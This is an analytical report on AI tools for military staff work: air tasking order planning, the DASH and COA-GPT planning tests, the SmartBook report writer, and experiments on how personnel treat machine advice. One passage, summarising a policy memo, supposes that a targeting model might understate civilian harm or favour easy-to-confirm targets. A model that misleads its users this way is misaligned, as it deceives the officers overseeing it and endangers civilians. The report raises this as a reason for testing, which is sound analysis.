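| Choosing weapons | 48 to 18, together with allocation | Match weapons to targets and find units to deliver them | Gathering facts on weapons, aircraft and crews; people still choose |
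| Allocation | 48 to 18, together with choosing weapons | Assign and sequence aircraft, crews and tankers | Building the schedule |
| Producing the orders | 18 to 12 | Write the air tasking order and its supporting documents | Generating the documents, including versions for allies |
| Execution and assessment | From 0 | Fly the missions and judge their effects | Outside the analysis, since tools already exist |

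Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the software to speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. The stages from target development to the finished orders do add up to 60 hours (24 + 30 + 6), but they overlap, so only 48 hours elapse. Even if software reduced that time to nothing, 24 hours would remain, 12 for the initial guidance and 12 between the issue of the order and the first missions. Crews and ground staff presumably need much of the last 12 hours to prepare.

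Their estimates for particular stages imply a smaller gain. They think that allocation, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, might take a few. If "a few" means three, the saving is 9 to 15 hours. If reviewing machine-written orders takes one hour, compared with six to produce them now, the staff saves another five. The cycle would then last between 52 and 58 hours. Faster target development could shorten it further, but they do not say by how much.

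The greater benefit may be flexibility. Planners fix the target list 36 hours before execution. Adding a target after that means taking aircraft from another mission, which changes the refuelling plan and, in turn, other missions. People can seldom work through these changes in the time available. A few aircraft stand by for urgent targets, but not enough for dozens. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, one of the two researchers saw the American commander, General Tommy Franks, repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to strike targets that his staff had already identified. A scheduling program could quickly work out the consequences of a change and offer planners several options.

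Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software could reliably choose weapons and plan individual missions, and they leave those tasks to experienced people. A trial at the US Army War College supports this caution. Wilcox and Pfaff report that staff there used Donovan, a commercial system built on language models, in a week-long war game in May 2025. When they asked it for movement times, it produced a guess from its database instead of calculating an answer. It also could not reason about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. The programme that paid for the licences could not pay for further development, so Donovan did not improve.

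That trial is 18 months old, a long time for language models, and current systems can pass a calculation to a separate program. The failure is therefore weak evidence against a design that leaves scheduling to ordinary algorithms. It is more relevant to a headquarters that buys a general chatbot and asks it for a movement table. The account of the procurement problem is probably less dated than the technical findings.

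Both process analyses are projections, and nobody has tried either system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco state that the solutions they propose do not exist, though some components may be in development. Of the newer Air Force planning tools they list, they believe only KRADOS runs on live data in real air operations centres. Their work shows in detail where software could fit into a process, but it can't show how many hours the software would save a staff or how many errors it would remove or add.

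### Access to the force's own data

In both cases, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the main obstacle is access to data about the force itself, and that writing the software is easier. They give the example of a target that requires four long-range missiles. The scheduling program finds a squadron with two available pilots and two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two missiles. But the pilots need a current qualification for that missile, and the squadron keeps its own record of who has one. If the program can't read that record, somebody has to call the squadron and ask.

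The same is true of truck drivers, ammunition depots and aircraft under repair. All this information exists, but units often regard it as local administrative data and are reluctant to share it. They worry that outsiders will misread the figures or find mistakes in them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these worries reasonable, but think units should respond by helping to design how the software uses their data.

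Orders from above have not yet solved the problem. A Pentagon review called for common data standards in 2006. Since then, American forces have become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of their own units, but have made little progress in sharing data on stocks, vehicles and crews. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the department to publish catalogues of its data and open access to it. Ten months later, Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants its units to use more data* that many units were not built to do so.

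Ukraine's experience suggests that a force can do better when it has to. Ukraine's DELTA system has replaced some paper reports and, according to Matei and Reed, proved compatible with 15 command systems from 10 countries at a NATO trial in July 2024. But DELTA grew out of a digital map of the battlefield, and battlefield information is what American forces share best, so its success does not show that stock and crew records would be as easy to connect.

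Poorly organised data complicates the argument for staff software. Officers spend hours on clerical work largely because the information sits in scattered files, which is also why software cannot simply take over the work. The headquarters that would gain most from the proposed systems may be the least able to use them now. Software is much closer to being useful today for tasks whose inputs already reach the staff in digital form, such as summarising overnight messages, than for planning resupply for a whole corps.

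### Whether people still make the choice

The premises about catching errors and keeping a human responsible face a more fundamental objection. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject the presumption that these systems preserve human judgement because they only inform the use of force. They argue that the systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

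Their example is a targeting analyst who asks for a ranked list of targets. The system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, and gives each target a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. The analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The system offers a weapon with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the added harm against the risk that the target escapes.

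In this account, people make every decision, but they choose among the options and targets the system presents. They don't consider options it never generated or examine targets it ranked too low for them to notice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that time pressure makes the output hard to verify, especially when one recommendation combines several steps of analysis. Officers who stop doing the analysis themselves may also lose the skill they need to check it.

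The memo also lists ways the model itself might mislead its users. It might understate civilian harm because an accurate figure would complicate the mission, or favour minor targets because they are easy to confirm. Researchers have seen failures of these general kinds in experiments with advanced models. The memo gives no case of a military system behaving this way, so its list is a reason to test such systems rather than evidence of how they behave.

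The best reply is that staffs have always shaped their commanders' choices, so if that were enough to rule out software, it would rule out staffs too. Matei and Reed describe the Army's planning process as one that deliberately filters information, so that each level receives what it needs and little else. They cite research showing that more information improves decisions up to a point, then makes them worse. Even without AI, a commander chooses among a few courses of action that other people wrote, based on facts that other people selected.

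The existing process has dangers too, such as outdated target lists. Faster drafting can also leave more time for checking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that a staff that gets a resupply plan in minutes could spend the hours saved reviewing it and exploring alternatives.

This reply rebuts the general claim that such systems take the decision away from people, but it does not show that people will catch the systems' errors. A commander can ask a staff officer why a course of action was dropped, and the officer can usually give the real reason, whereas a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Different staff sections also tend to make different mistakes, while one model serving all of them can leave the same thing out of every section's work.

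Nothing ensures that the time saved goes to review, either. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves warn that leaders may use the extra speed to cut the time and people allowed for difficult judgements, and that officers may check less because they assume the system has already done so. The two process analyses cannot establish whether this happens, which would require experiments and field evidence.

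The stakes and the ease of checking also differ between outputs. A wrong stock figure usually wastes fuel and sleep, though it can also leave an artillery unit without ammunition, which is far more serious. A wrong entry on a target list may lead to civilian deaths. Rosen and Anderson-Samways draw nearly all their examples from targeting, where their objection is strongest. It is much weaker when applied to a program that reformats stock reports.

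Errors that are easy to check can still get through if nobody checks them. In Barron's fuel example, the error passes through company, battalion and brigade, and an officer at each level could have stopped it with a call. Barron blames a culture of preferring a bad report on time to an accurate one slightly late. The premise about errors therefore holds for most staff documents only in the sense that somebody could find the mistake.

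Human responsibility does not close this gap, because a commander can be legally responsible for an attack without having been able to judge the recommendation behind it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves such a system, and they want operators to review every machine-generated target carefully at each stage. Of these two measures, only the review could prevent an error, and it takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

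### Autonomous weapons are advancing too

The comparison also depends on how realistic autonomous weapons are. The technology for some of them has worked for decades. Besides the Harpy, the American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis have had automatic modes since the 1980s. These weapons detect distinctive signatures, such as those of a radar beam or an incoming missile. Telling a combatant from a civilian in a town is much harder, and so is writing a sound plan for a division. For both weapons and staff work, narrow tasks are more workable than ambitious ones.

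Governments are also investing heavily in unmanned forces. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to put the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The command needs legislation from Congress, but according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers in the meantime.

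The command's name suggests more autonomy than its mission requires. The memo makes it responsible for unmanned systems in general, which can include drones that a soldier steers and fires by remote control, and these are not autonomous weapons. The plan therefore shows a strong commitment to drones but gives less indication of how many will select their own targets. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) also describes severe technical and structural bottlenecks in buying and deploying drones. Institutions hold back both staff tools and autonomous weapons, but the weapons have one advantage, because a drone can carry the sensors it needs to find a target, whereas a resupply planner depends on figures from dozens of units.

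Autonomous weapons remain much more contested politically than AI for staff work, but no general ban is close. The 128 states that belong to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, which decide by consensus, met in Geneva in November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented them from opening negotiations on a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The meeting instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating binding rules.

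The diplomatic talks cover only autonomous weapons, so they leave out both software that drafts supply orders and software that ranks targets for a person to approve. Staff software is therefore more acceptable than autonomous weapons, but this is partly because of how diplomats set the scope of the talks. Software that writes stock reports is far less dangerous than an autonomous weapon, but the difference is much smaller for software that produces a target list an officer approves in seconds.

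Armed forces can use AI for both staff work and autonomous weapons. Each drone produces video that someone has to watch and needs batteries, spare parts and munitions, so buying drones in large numbers gives staffs more to review and more to supply.

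## Controlled tests of machine-written reports and plans

A controlled test measures how well existing software does a set task, often in comparison with people doing the same work, whereas the process analyses estimate what software could do for a staff. The main public tests of machine-written reports use news and other open sources, and the main public tests of machine-written plans use simulated battles.

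### SmartBook, an early report writer

SmartBook writes situation reports for intelligence analysts from news articles. *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) describes how the team built the system and tested it, mainly on news about the war in Ukraine. The team included a researcher from the US Army Research Laboratory. The language models they used are now several generations old, so the system's scores are mostly of historical interest. The study is still useful because the team recorded what a professional changed in the system's drafts.

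SmartBook divides a crisis into two-week periods. Within each period, it groups news items that share many words, so that each group covers one major event, and writes a headline for the group. It then searches Google News with that headline to find more articles. GPT-4 proposes questions that an analyst might ask about the event, such as why one side attacked, and another program removes duplicates. For each question, a smaller model picks out sentences that seem to answer it, and a second model scores them and keeps the five most relevant passages. GPT-4 summarises these passages, with citations that the analyst can follow back to the articles. SmartBook does not check whether the news sources are credible.

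Ten military analysts with one to ten years' experience writing intelligence reports helped to design SmartBook and then tried it. Eight of them considered its information accurate and reliable. At first they examined its sources closely, but they checked less as they got used to it. By the end, three felt no need for research beyond what SmartBook showed them, while three others still did. Analysts who check less after a run of good results are more likely to miss a rare error, a problem that experiments on trust examine more directly.

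An expert with ten years' experience in intelligence analysis then edited 94 randomly chosen summaries until they met professional standards. The expert deleted 2.3 percent of the text, inserted 49.6 percent, and left 15 percent of the summaries unchanged. If both text percentages refer to the original length, a 100-word summary lost about two words and gained about 50 on average. Of the summaries that needed changes, more than half were incomplete, 18.6 percent contained inaccurate information and 14.6 percent irrelevant information.

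Much of what the expert added was analysis. In a passage on Russia's use of "kamikaze" drones, for example, the expert explained that their low price allows Russia to launch them in large numbers and that Moscow might be running low on long-range missiles. The draft was a usable start, but it lacked much of what a commander would want to know, and the expert had to supply it. The editing study measured changes to the text but not the time they took, so it doesn't show whether editing the draft was faster than writing from scratch.

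### Why a good draft can have poor citations

Gangi Reddy and colleagues also used a language model to check the citations. The model classified 69.2 percent of sentences as fully supported by the passages they cited (citation recall) and 64.7 percent of citations as relevant to their sentence (citation precision).

The expert kept nearly all the text, although about three sentences in ten lacked full support. Both results can hold because the citation check fails a true sentence that cites the wrong article, and the expert would still keep that sentence. The check also fails sentences that go slightly beyond their source, and the model doing the checking makes mistakes.

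Deletions are also a poor measure of how serious the errors are. One summary in the paper says that a missile attack on Dnipro killed nine people, "including a 15-year old girl, Kyrylo Tymoshenko". Tymoshenko was a male official in the Ukrainian president's office, and presumably the person who announced the deaths. Correcting this mistake means deleting only two of the summary's 117 words, or less than 2 percent of the text.

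The citation scores matter more to an officer who must approve a draft than the share of text an expert would delete, because following a citation is the quickest way to check a sentence. If a third of the citations are irrelevant, the officer will either spend time searching for the right source or stop looking.

### Tests of reports since 2025

Newer systems cite their sources better. A July 2026 review by Palmieri and colleagues reports further results for the one open-source intelligence system with a measured hallucination rate. The system used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and scored 92 percent for factual accuracy and 96 percent for citation accuracy. It failed to complete 11 percent of its tasks. In a headquarters, those failures would probably cause less trouble than the 4 percent hallucination rate, because staff would notice a missing report. The test conditions were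 favourable, so the system's scores are not directly comparable with SmartBook's.

The most realistic test in the review is CyberThreat-Eval (2026), which follows the work of Microsoft's security analysts. The models had to sort 488 articles, search 55 web pages for details and draft reports, which experts judged. No model wrote an acceptable report on the harder questions, such as which of several similar groups was behind an attack. Yet on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, GPT-4o had scored 91 percent against an average of 72 percent for 30 human experts. Models have improved a great deal since, and the failures in CyberThreat-Eval may already be out of date. Even so, a high score on questions with one right answer is weak evidence that a model can weigh incomplete reports and write up the result.

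Sorting is also easier than extracting details. Palmieri and colleagues describe a test of seven chatbots on Twitter posts about computer security. GPT-4 scored 0.94 out of 1 at recognising relevant posts, on a measure that combines missed posts and false alarms. But the chatbots scored about 25 percent below specialised models at picking out names and technical identifiers. These chatbots are old too, but the result suggests that a staff should test each step separately, because software that finds the right reports may still miss the unit names in them.

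None of these tests used reports from a command staff. The closest public comparison is still Kumar's study of disaster reports, in which machine-written reports covered the same headings as professional ones but lacked most of the official figures.

In another experiment that Palmieri and colleagues review, ten professional threat hunters, who look for intruders in computer networks, judged a mixture of real and fake threat reports. They accepted the fake reports as true about as often as the real ones. The researchers had generated the fakes with GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's. Ten people are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that an approver needs to see a report's sources and cannot rely on how professional the text sounds.

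A more accurate report helps a headquarters only if it leads someone to make a better decision. Palmieri and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether AI support made decisions faster or more accurate, or brought people's confidence closer to how often they were right. Their review did not set out to cover military staffs, and only four of its studies dealt mainly with decision support, compared with 14 on collecting information. Tests of military planning software come closer to measuring decisions, because they score plans that a commander could choose.

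### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force ran three such tests in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The team responsible for the Advanced Battle Management System, which is meant to connect Air Force and Space Force units, organised the tests. In each test, software developers spent a week or two building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

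| | DASH-1 | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | Summer 2025 | September 2025 |
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Match weapons to targets | Produce whole courses of action |
| Developers | Four companies and an Air Force team | Six companies and an Air Force team | Six companies and an Air Force team |
| Operators | American and Canadian | Battle management crews | American, Canadian and British |
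| Official result on speed | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Official result on quality | Errors on a par with people's | Accuracy on a par with people's | 97 percent of the best tool's plans valid, against 48 percent of people's |

The battle managers in DASH-1 had to decide what they could do about each person, vehicle or site that appeared in the simulation, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. According to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), they first worked through a combat scenario without the new tools, then used the tools in similar but not identical scenarios. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as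 many valid solutions.

Because everyone worked without the tools first, practice may account for part of the improvement, though probably not for a sevenfold gain in speed. A better design would have had half the crews start with the tools. "On a par" can also be misleading when the amount of output differs. If people give ten answers, two of them wrong, and software gives 30, six of them wrong, the error rate is the same, but somebody has to find six wrong answers instead of two.

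### DASH-2 and plans that would not work

The second experiment produced much more output. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, was more cautious when he spoke to reporters soon afterwards. He said that the software had written ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took some 16 minutes to write three, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

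General Claude described the errors as subtle. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is a plan that assigns a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud, which the sensor may not detect. Despite the headline, this is closer to an omission than a hallucination. An officer can find such an error only by knowing how the weapon works and checking the weather. Claude blamed the errors on the two-week development time and expected later versions to make fewer.

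The two accounts are compatible. People also write plans that fail, so software can be as accurate as a tired crew and still be wrong quite often. Henley mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and says that a single change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. The 6,000 solutions to 20 problems come to 300 per problem, of which 90 would be wrong at 70 percent validity and 30 at 90 percent. No crew could examine them all, so a second program has to choose which ones people see. How well it chooses may matter more than the average quality of the solutions.

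The speed comparison also leaves out the time people need to check the plans. If an officer checks all ten of the software's plans, the crew beats its old time of 16 minutes only if each check takes less than about 95 seconds. If the officer checks just three, each check can take more than five minutes and the crew still finishes sooner. The software would save time even with careful checking, as long as the crew checked only some of the plans, but the saving would be far smaller than the 400-fold difference in output that Breaking Defense calculated.

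### DASH-3 and the score of 97 percent

In the third experiment, the crews and the software had to turn a commander's intent into whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the crews' plans. The crews typically took about 19 minutes. The software was much faster, though the official figures do not quite agree: it took under a minute but was "up to 90%" faster, and a 90 percent cut from 19 minutes would leave nearly two.

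Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, added several caveats about the human score in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems included protecting a Navy ship that had lost power and investigating a strange electronic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put the crews under pressure and gave them an hour for the problems. They also replaced the classified performance data that crews normally use with unclassified approximations.

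Both the crews and the software received about 20 pages of briefing material, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile performance. The crews forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had put the data into a common format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. This preparation was legitimate engineering, and a headquarters could do the same for a standing task. But the 97 percent figure reflects both the software and the preparation, which a staff with stock figures in dozens of incompatible spreadsheets would first have to do itself.

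The comparison also sets the best of seven tools against typical human performance, and the top scorer in a group has usually had some luck. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans and each plan had an 85 percent chance of being valid, the top tool would score about 94 percent on average. Luck on this scale does not explain a 49-point lead over the crews, but the winner would probably score lower in a repeat. A fuller comparison would give the scores of all seven tools and of the best human crew. The crews' 48 percent is the share of their proposed plans that were valid, so it does not mean that they failed at half the problems. A crew that proposes three options, one of them valid, scores only 33 percent but still has a plan it can use, if it can tell which one is valid.

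The error in Claude's example from DASH-2 involved weather, which DASH-3 tested only lightly. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced some of its effects by hand, such as closed airfields and delays. Henley does not mention cloud over targets. The improvement from DASH-2 to DASH-3 may therefore be partly due to a scenario in which the earlier kind of error was less likely.

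Ohlund also said that the team observed no hallucinations, but the Air Force's account omits how many outputs they checked. As a rule of thumb, if n independent checks turn up no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 10 percent after 30 checks and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

A plan can pass as valid and still need a good deal of work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for use by planning staffs. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force participant who was initially sceptical, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. In the team's model of battle management, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If software did all 13 steps, each with an independent 97 percent chance of being right, about two thirds of the finished plans would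 contain no error (0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67), though people would catch some of the mistakes along the way.

After what Ohlund called a fruitful year, the Air Force planned three more events in the series, starting in May 2026, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The May event was a larger version called MASH. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026), which quotes Ohlund, reports that the analysis was still under way in July, but early trends again showed much faster decisions. In the next experiment, a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that data on the crew's workload supported the idea that the two services face similar problems in making decisions. This finding is useful for designing shared software, but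 it does not show whether the 97 percent figure would hold with experienced crews, realistic data and bad weather.

### COA-GPT, from a video game to Fort Irwin

The US Army has its own planning software, COA-GPT, which uses a GPT language model to draft courses of action (COAs). Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested an early version at the Army Research Laboratory and, in *COA-GPT*, published far more detail than the Air Force has about DASH. They used a modified version of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II, in which an American force of 16 units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The software received the mission, the terrain, the position of every unit and excerpts from military doctrine. It produced a plan within seconds, with one order for each unit.

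The score rose by 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It fell by 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge. Each version of the software wrote five plans, and the researchers simulated each plan ten times. Even without human help, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The researchers also tested versions that revised their plans after human feedback. The best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert who had played the scenario 15 times.

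Despite the near tie, COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the earlier systems did, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most. The scoring helps explain how a plan with heavier losses could do so well. Destroying ten units and losing nine earns the same net 10 points as destroying six and losing five, although few commanders would regard those results as equal. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the losses were higher because COA-GPT gave its orders once, at the start, whereas the expert and the earlier systems could react throughout the battle. That difference put COA-GPT at a disadvantage in the test, but the result also shows the danger of following its first plan to the end.

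Other features of the test made it easier for the software. The enemy defended fixed positions, apart from aircraft on a set patrol, and COA-GPT had the location of every enemy unit. The human feedback was the same two instructions each time: to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and to divide the remaining force in a specified way. These instructions reduced the variation between plans and improved the scores, but they came from people who already understood the scenario. StarCraft II involves little chance, so ten simulations of one plan give similar results. The 50 runs for each version are therefore closer to five independent observations than to 50, and a gap of 3.4 percent is too small to rank the software against the expert.

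By July 2026 the Army had taken COA-GPT to Fort Irwin for Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experiment. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a new version in which leaders at several headquarters can show the software what they want by drawing on a shared map. This addresses a weakness of the laboratory version, which relied on typed instructions that had to spell out coordinates. The Army published its account five days before the exercise ended and gave no scores. Its statement that the software could cut planning from days or hours to seconds describes the project's aim.

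The Army's researchers present COA-GPT as a testbed for studying how soldiers and AI plan together, including how such software changes a planning staff's work and which skills planners will need. These are sensible questions to ask before fielding it, and answering them will require measuring the people and the plans as well as the software's speed.

### Measuring whether decisions improve

Tests like these are good at exposing weak tools. If software fails on tidy data against an enemy that stays put, a headquarters has little reason to try it on harder problems. The tests can also locate faults that developers can fix, as DASH-2 did with the algorithm that needed one change, and they allow a fair comparison of tools on the same problems. Success under easy conditions is less informative, because the difficulties the test left out may be the ones that matter in a real headquarters.

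Decisions are harder to evaluate than plans. A plan is valid if it could work, but a commander has to choose the best of several, and a good choice can still end badly. A direct test would randomly assign staffs to work with or without the software and have them fight the same scenario against an opponent free to react. It would count the time spent checking the software's output, and the judges would not know which staffs had used the software.

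Such a test would have to be very large. If the software raised staffs' success rate from 50 to 60 percent of battles, a substantial gain, researchers would need about 385 battles in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. Few armed forces could stage nearly 800 staff exercises for one experiment. Computer simulations can run that many battles, but they usually replace the opponent with a script and the staff with a few typed instructions.

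A smaller test could at least show whether approvers can catch errors. Researchers could plant 50 known mistakes, such as a weapon unsuited to the weather or a possibility restated as a certainty, in otherwise sound drafts and have officers review the drafts under normal time pressure. If the officers caught 40, the catch rate would be 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. A headquarters could use an estimate that precise to judge whether its review catches most errors or very few. The published DASH and COA-GPT results don't include a catch rate.

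## Experiments on how soldiers treat machine advice

Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people decide whether to take a single piece of machine advice, which is a simpler task than reviewing a whole draft. People can accept bad advice, which lets the machine's errors through, or reject good advice, which loses the machine's benefit. Experiments on military personnel have mostly found that they reject advice too readily, although the tasks were unlike most staff work. Much of the legal and ethical writing on military AI assumes instead that officers will accept advice too readily.

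### Counting changed answers

In the usual design, a participant answers a question alone, receives advice, and may then change the answer. The researchers control whether the advice is right, and tell some participants that it comes from an algorithm and others that it comes from a human analyst. When an algorithm's advice contradicts the first answer, there are four possible outcomes. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) label them as follows.

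| | Advice is correct | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person changes the answer to match | Correct use | Automation bias |
| Person keeps the first answer | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

A trial in which the advice agrees with the person's first answer cannot measure reliance, because the person has no reason to change. The natural measure of automation bias is therefore the share of correct first answers that people change after wrong advice, and that of algorithm aversion is the share of wrong first answers that they keep after correct advice. For example, if 100 people answer correctly, then receive wrong advice, and 20 of them change their answers, the rate of automation bias is 20 percent. If another 100 answer wrongly, then receive correct advice, and 60 of them keep their answers, the rate of algorithm aversion is 60 percent.

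Comparison with a human adviser helps to interpret such figures. People who refuse 60 percent of correct advice from both a machine and a human analyst are stubborn, not particularly averse to algorithms.

How much a person should rely on advice depends on their own skill. In a task with two possible answers, an expert who is right 80 percent of the time becomes less accurate by deferring to an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time, while a beginner who is right 55 percent of the time becomes more accurate.

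### A survey of 9,000 people in nine countries

The West Point experiment reused a task from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and France. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden.

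In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were told either that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that testing was still under way. The advice was right about half the time under either description.

Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed 20 percent of their answers after advice from the algorithm, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret this pattern as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

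These percentages count all changes, including those that corrected a mistake, so they measure willingness to take advice rather than bias. The share of changes that corrected an error, rather than introducing one, is more direct evidence of judgement. Among participants who had done badly during practice, this share rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

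Participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how often they changed their answers. Those who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 percent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. An officer who knows the subject well may therefore be less likely to follow AI advice, whether that advice is right or wrong.

### Cadets at West Point

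In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis uses the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
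| Correct answers in practice | 77 percent | 52 percent |
| Answers changed after any advice | 14 percent | 23 percent |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 3.9 percent | 9.0 percent |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials where that advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 44.4 percent | 45.1 percent |

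On both measures of automation bias, the cadets made the error less than half as often as the public. The adjusted figures account for differences in AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. Their 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the cadets' figure is based on only 20 errors.

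The finding on algorithm aversion is much less secure. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and the public were about equally averse, and that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. They say the analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four ninths of them with AI advice, would give about 524 trials, which is close to the published total of 516. The total therefore seems to include trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed.

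If so, a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly would be counted as "rejecting" correct advice in about half the trials, because the advice matched the answer already given. A rough correction can be made by assuming that half the advice was correct and that first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds. About 200 of the cadets' 229 supposed rejections would then be agreements. The cadets would have rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them, and the public about 80 percent. These estimates are fragile because the real rounds were harder than the practice rounds, but they suggest that cadets may have been better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

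Cadets switched about as often for a human analyst as for the algorithm, so some of their errors may reflect how they treat advice in general. They switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are true, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. A headquarters that teaches officers to rely on test results also has to make sure the tests resemble the actual work.

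The experiment cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. The academy selects its students, so attendance was not random, and the cadets were American while the public sample came from nine countries. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people became familiar with chatbots in between. The researchers argue that the gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowing about technology, though their earlier survey found that background in AI affects how people treat its advice.

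They also acknowledge that the design could test whether participants followed bad advice, but not whether participants would miss something because no system had alerted them. Participants who kept their answers might also have been confident in them rather than distrustful of the algorithm. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

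### Strike decisions by Israeli personnel

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, used a more realistic tool. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real decision support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes. Some believed the information came from the system, others that it came from human intelligence officers.

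*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from officers than when it came from a machine, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The gap between the two groups disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

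This experiment compares approval rates between groups, whereas the aircraft task measured whether participants changed their first answer. Participants were less likely to approve a strike when the same case for it came from software rather than an officer, but a lower approval rate can still be too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 30 percent of the proposed strikes were justified, and that participants approved 70 percent of those from officers and 60 percent of those from software. They would be averse to the algorithm relative to the officers but would still approve far too many of the strikes it proposed.

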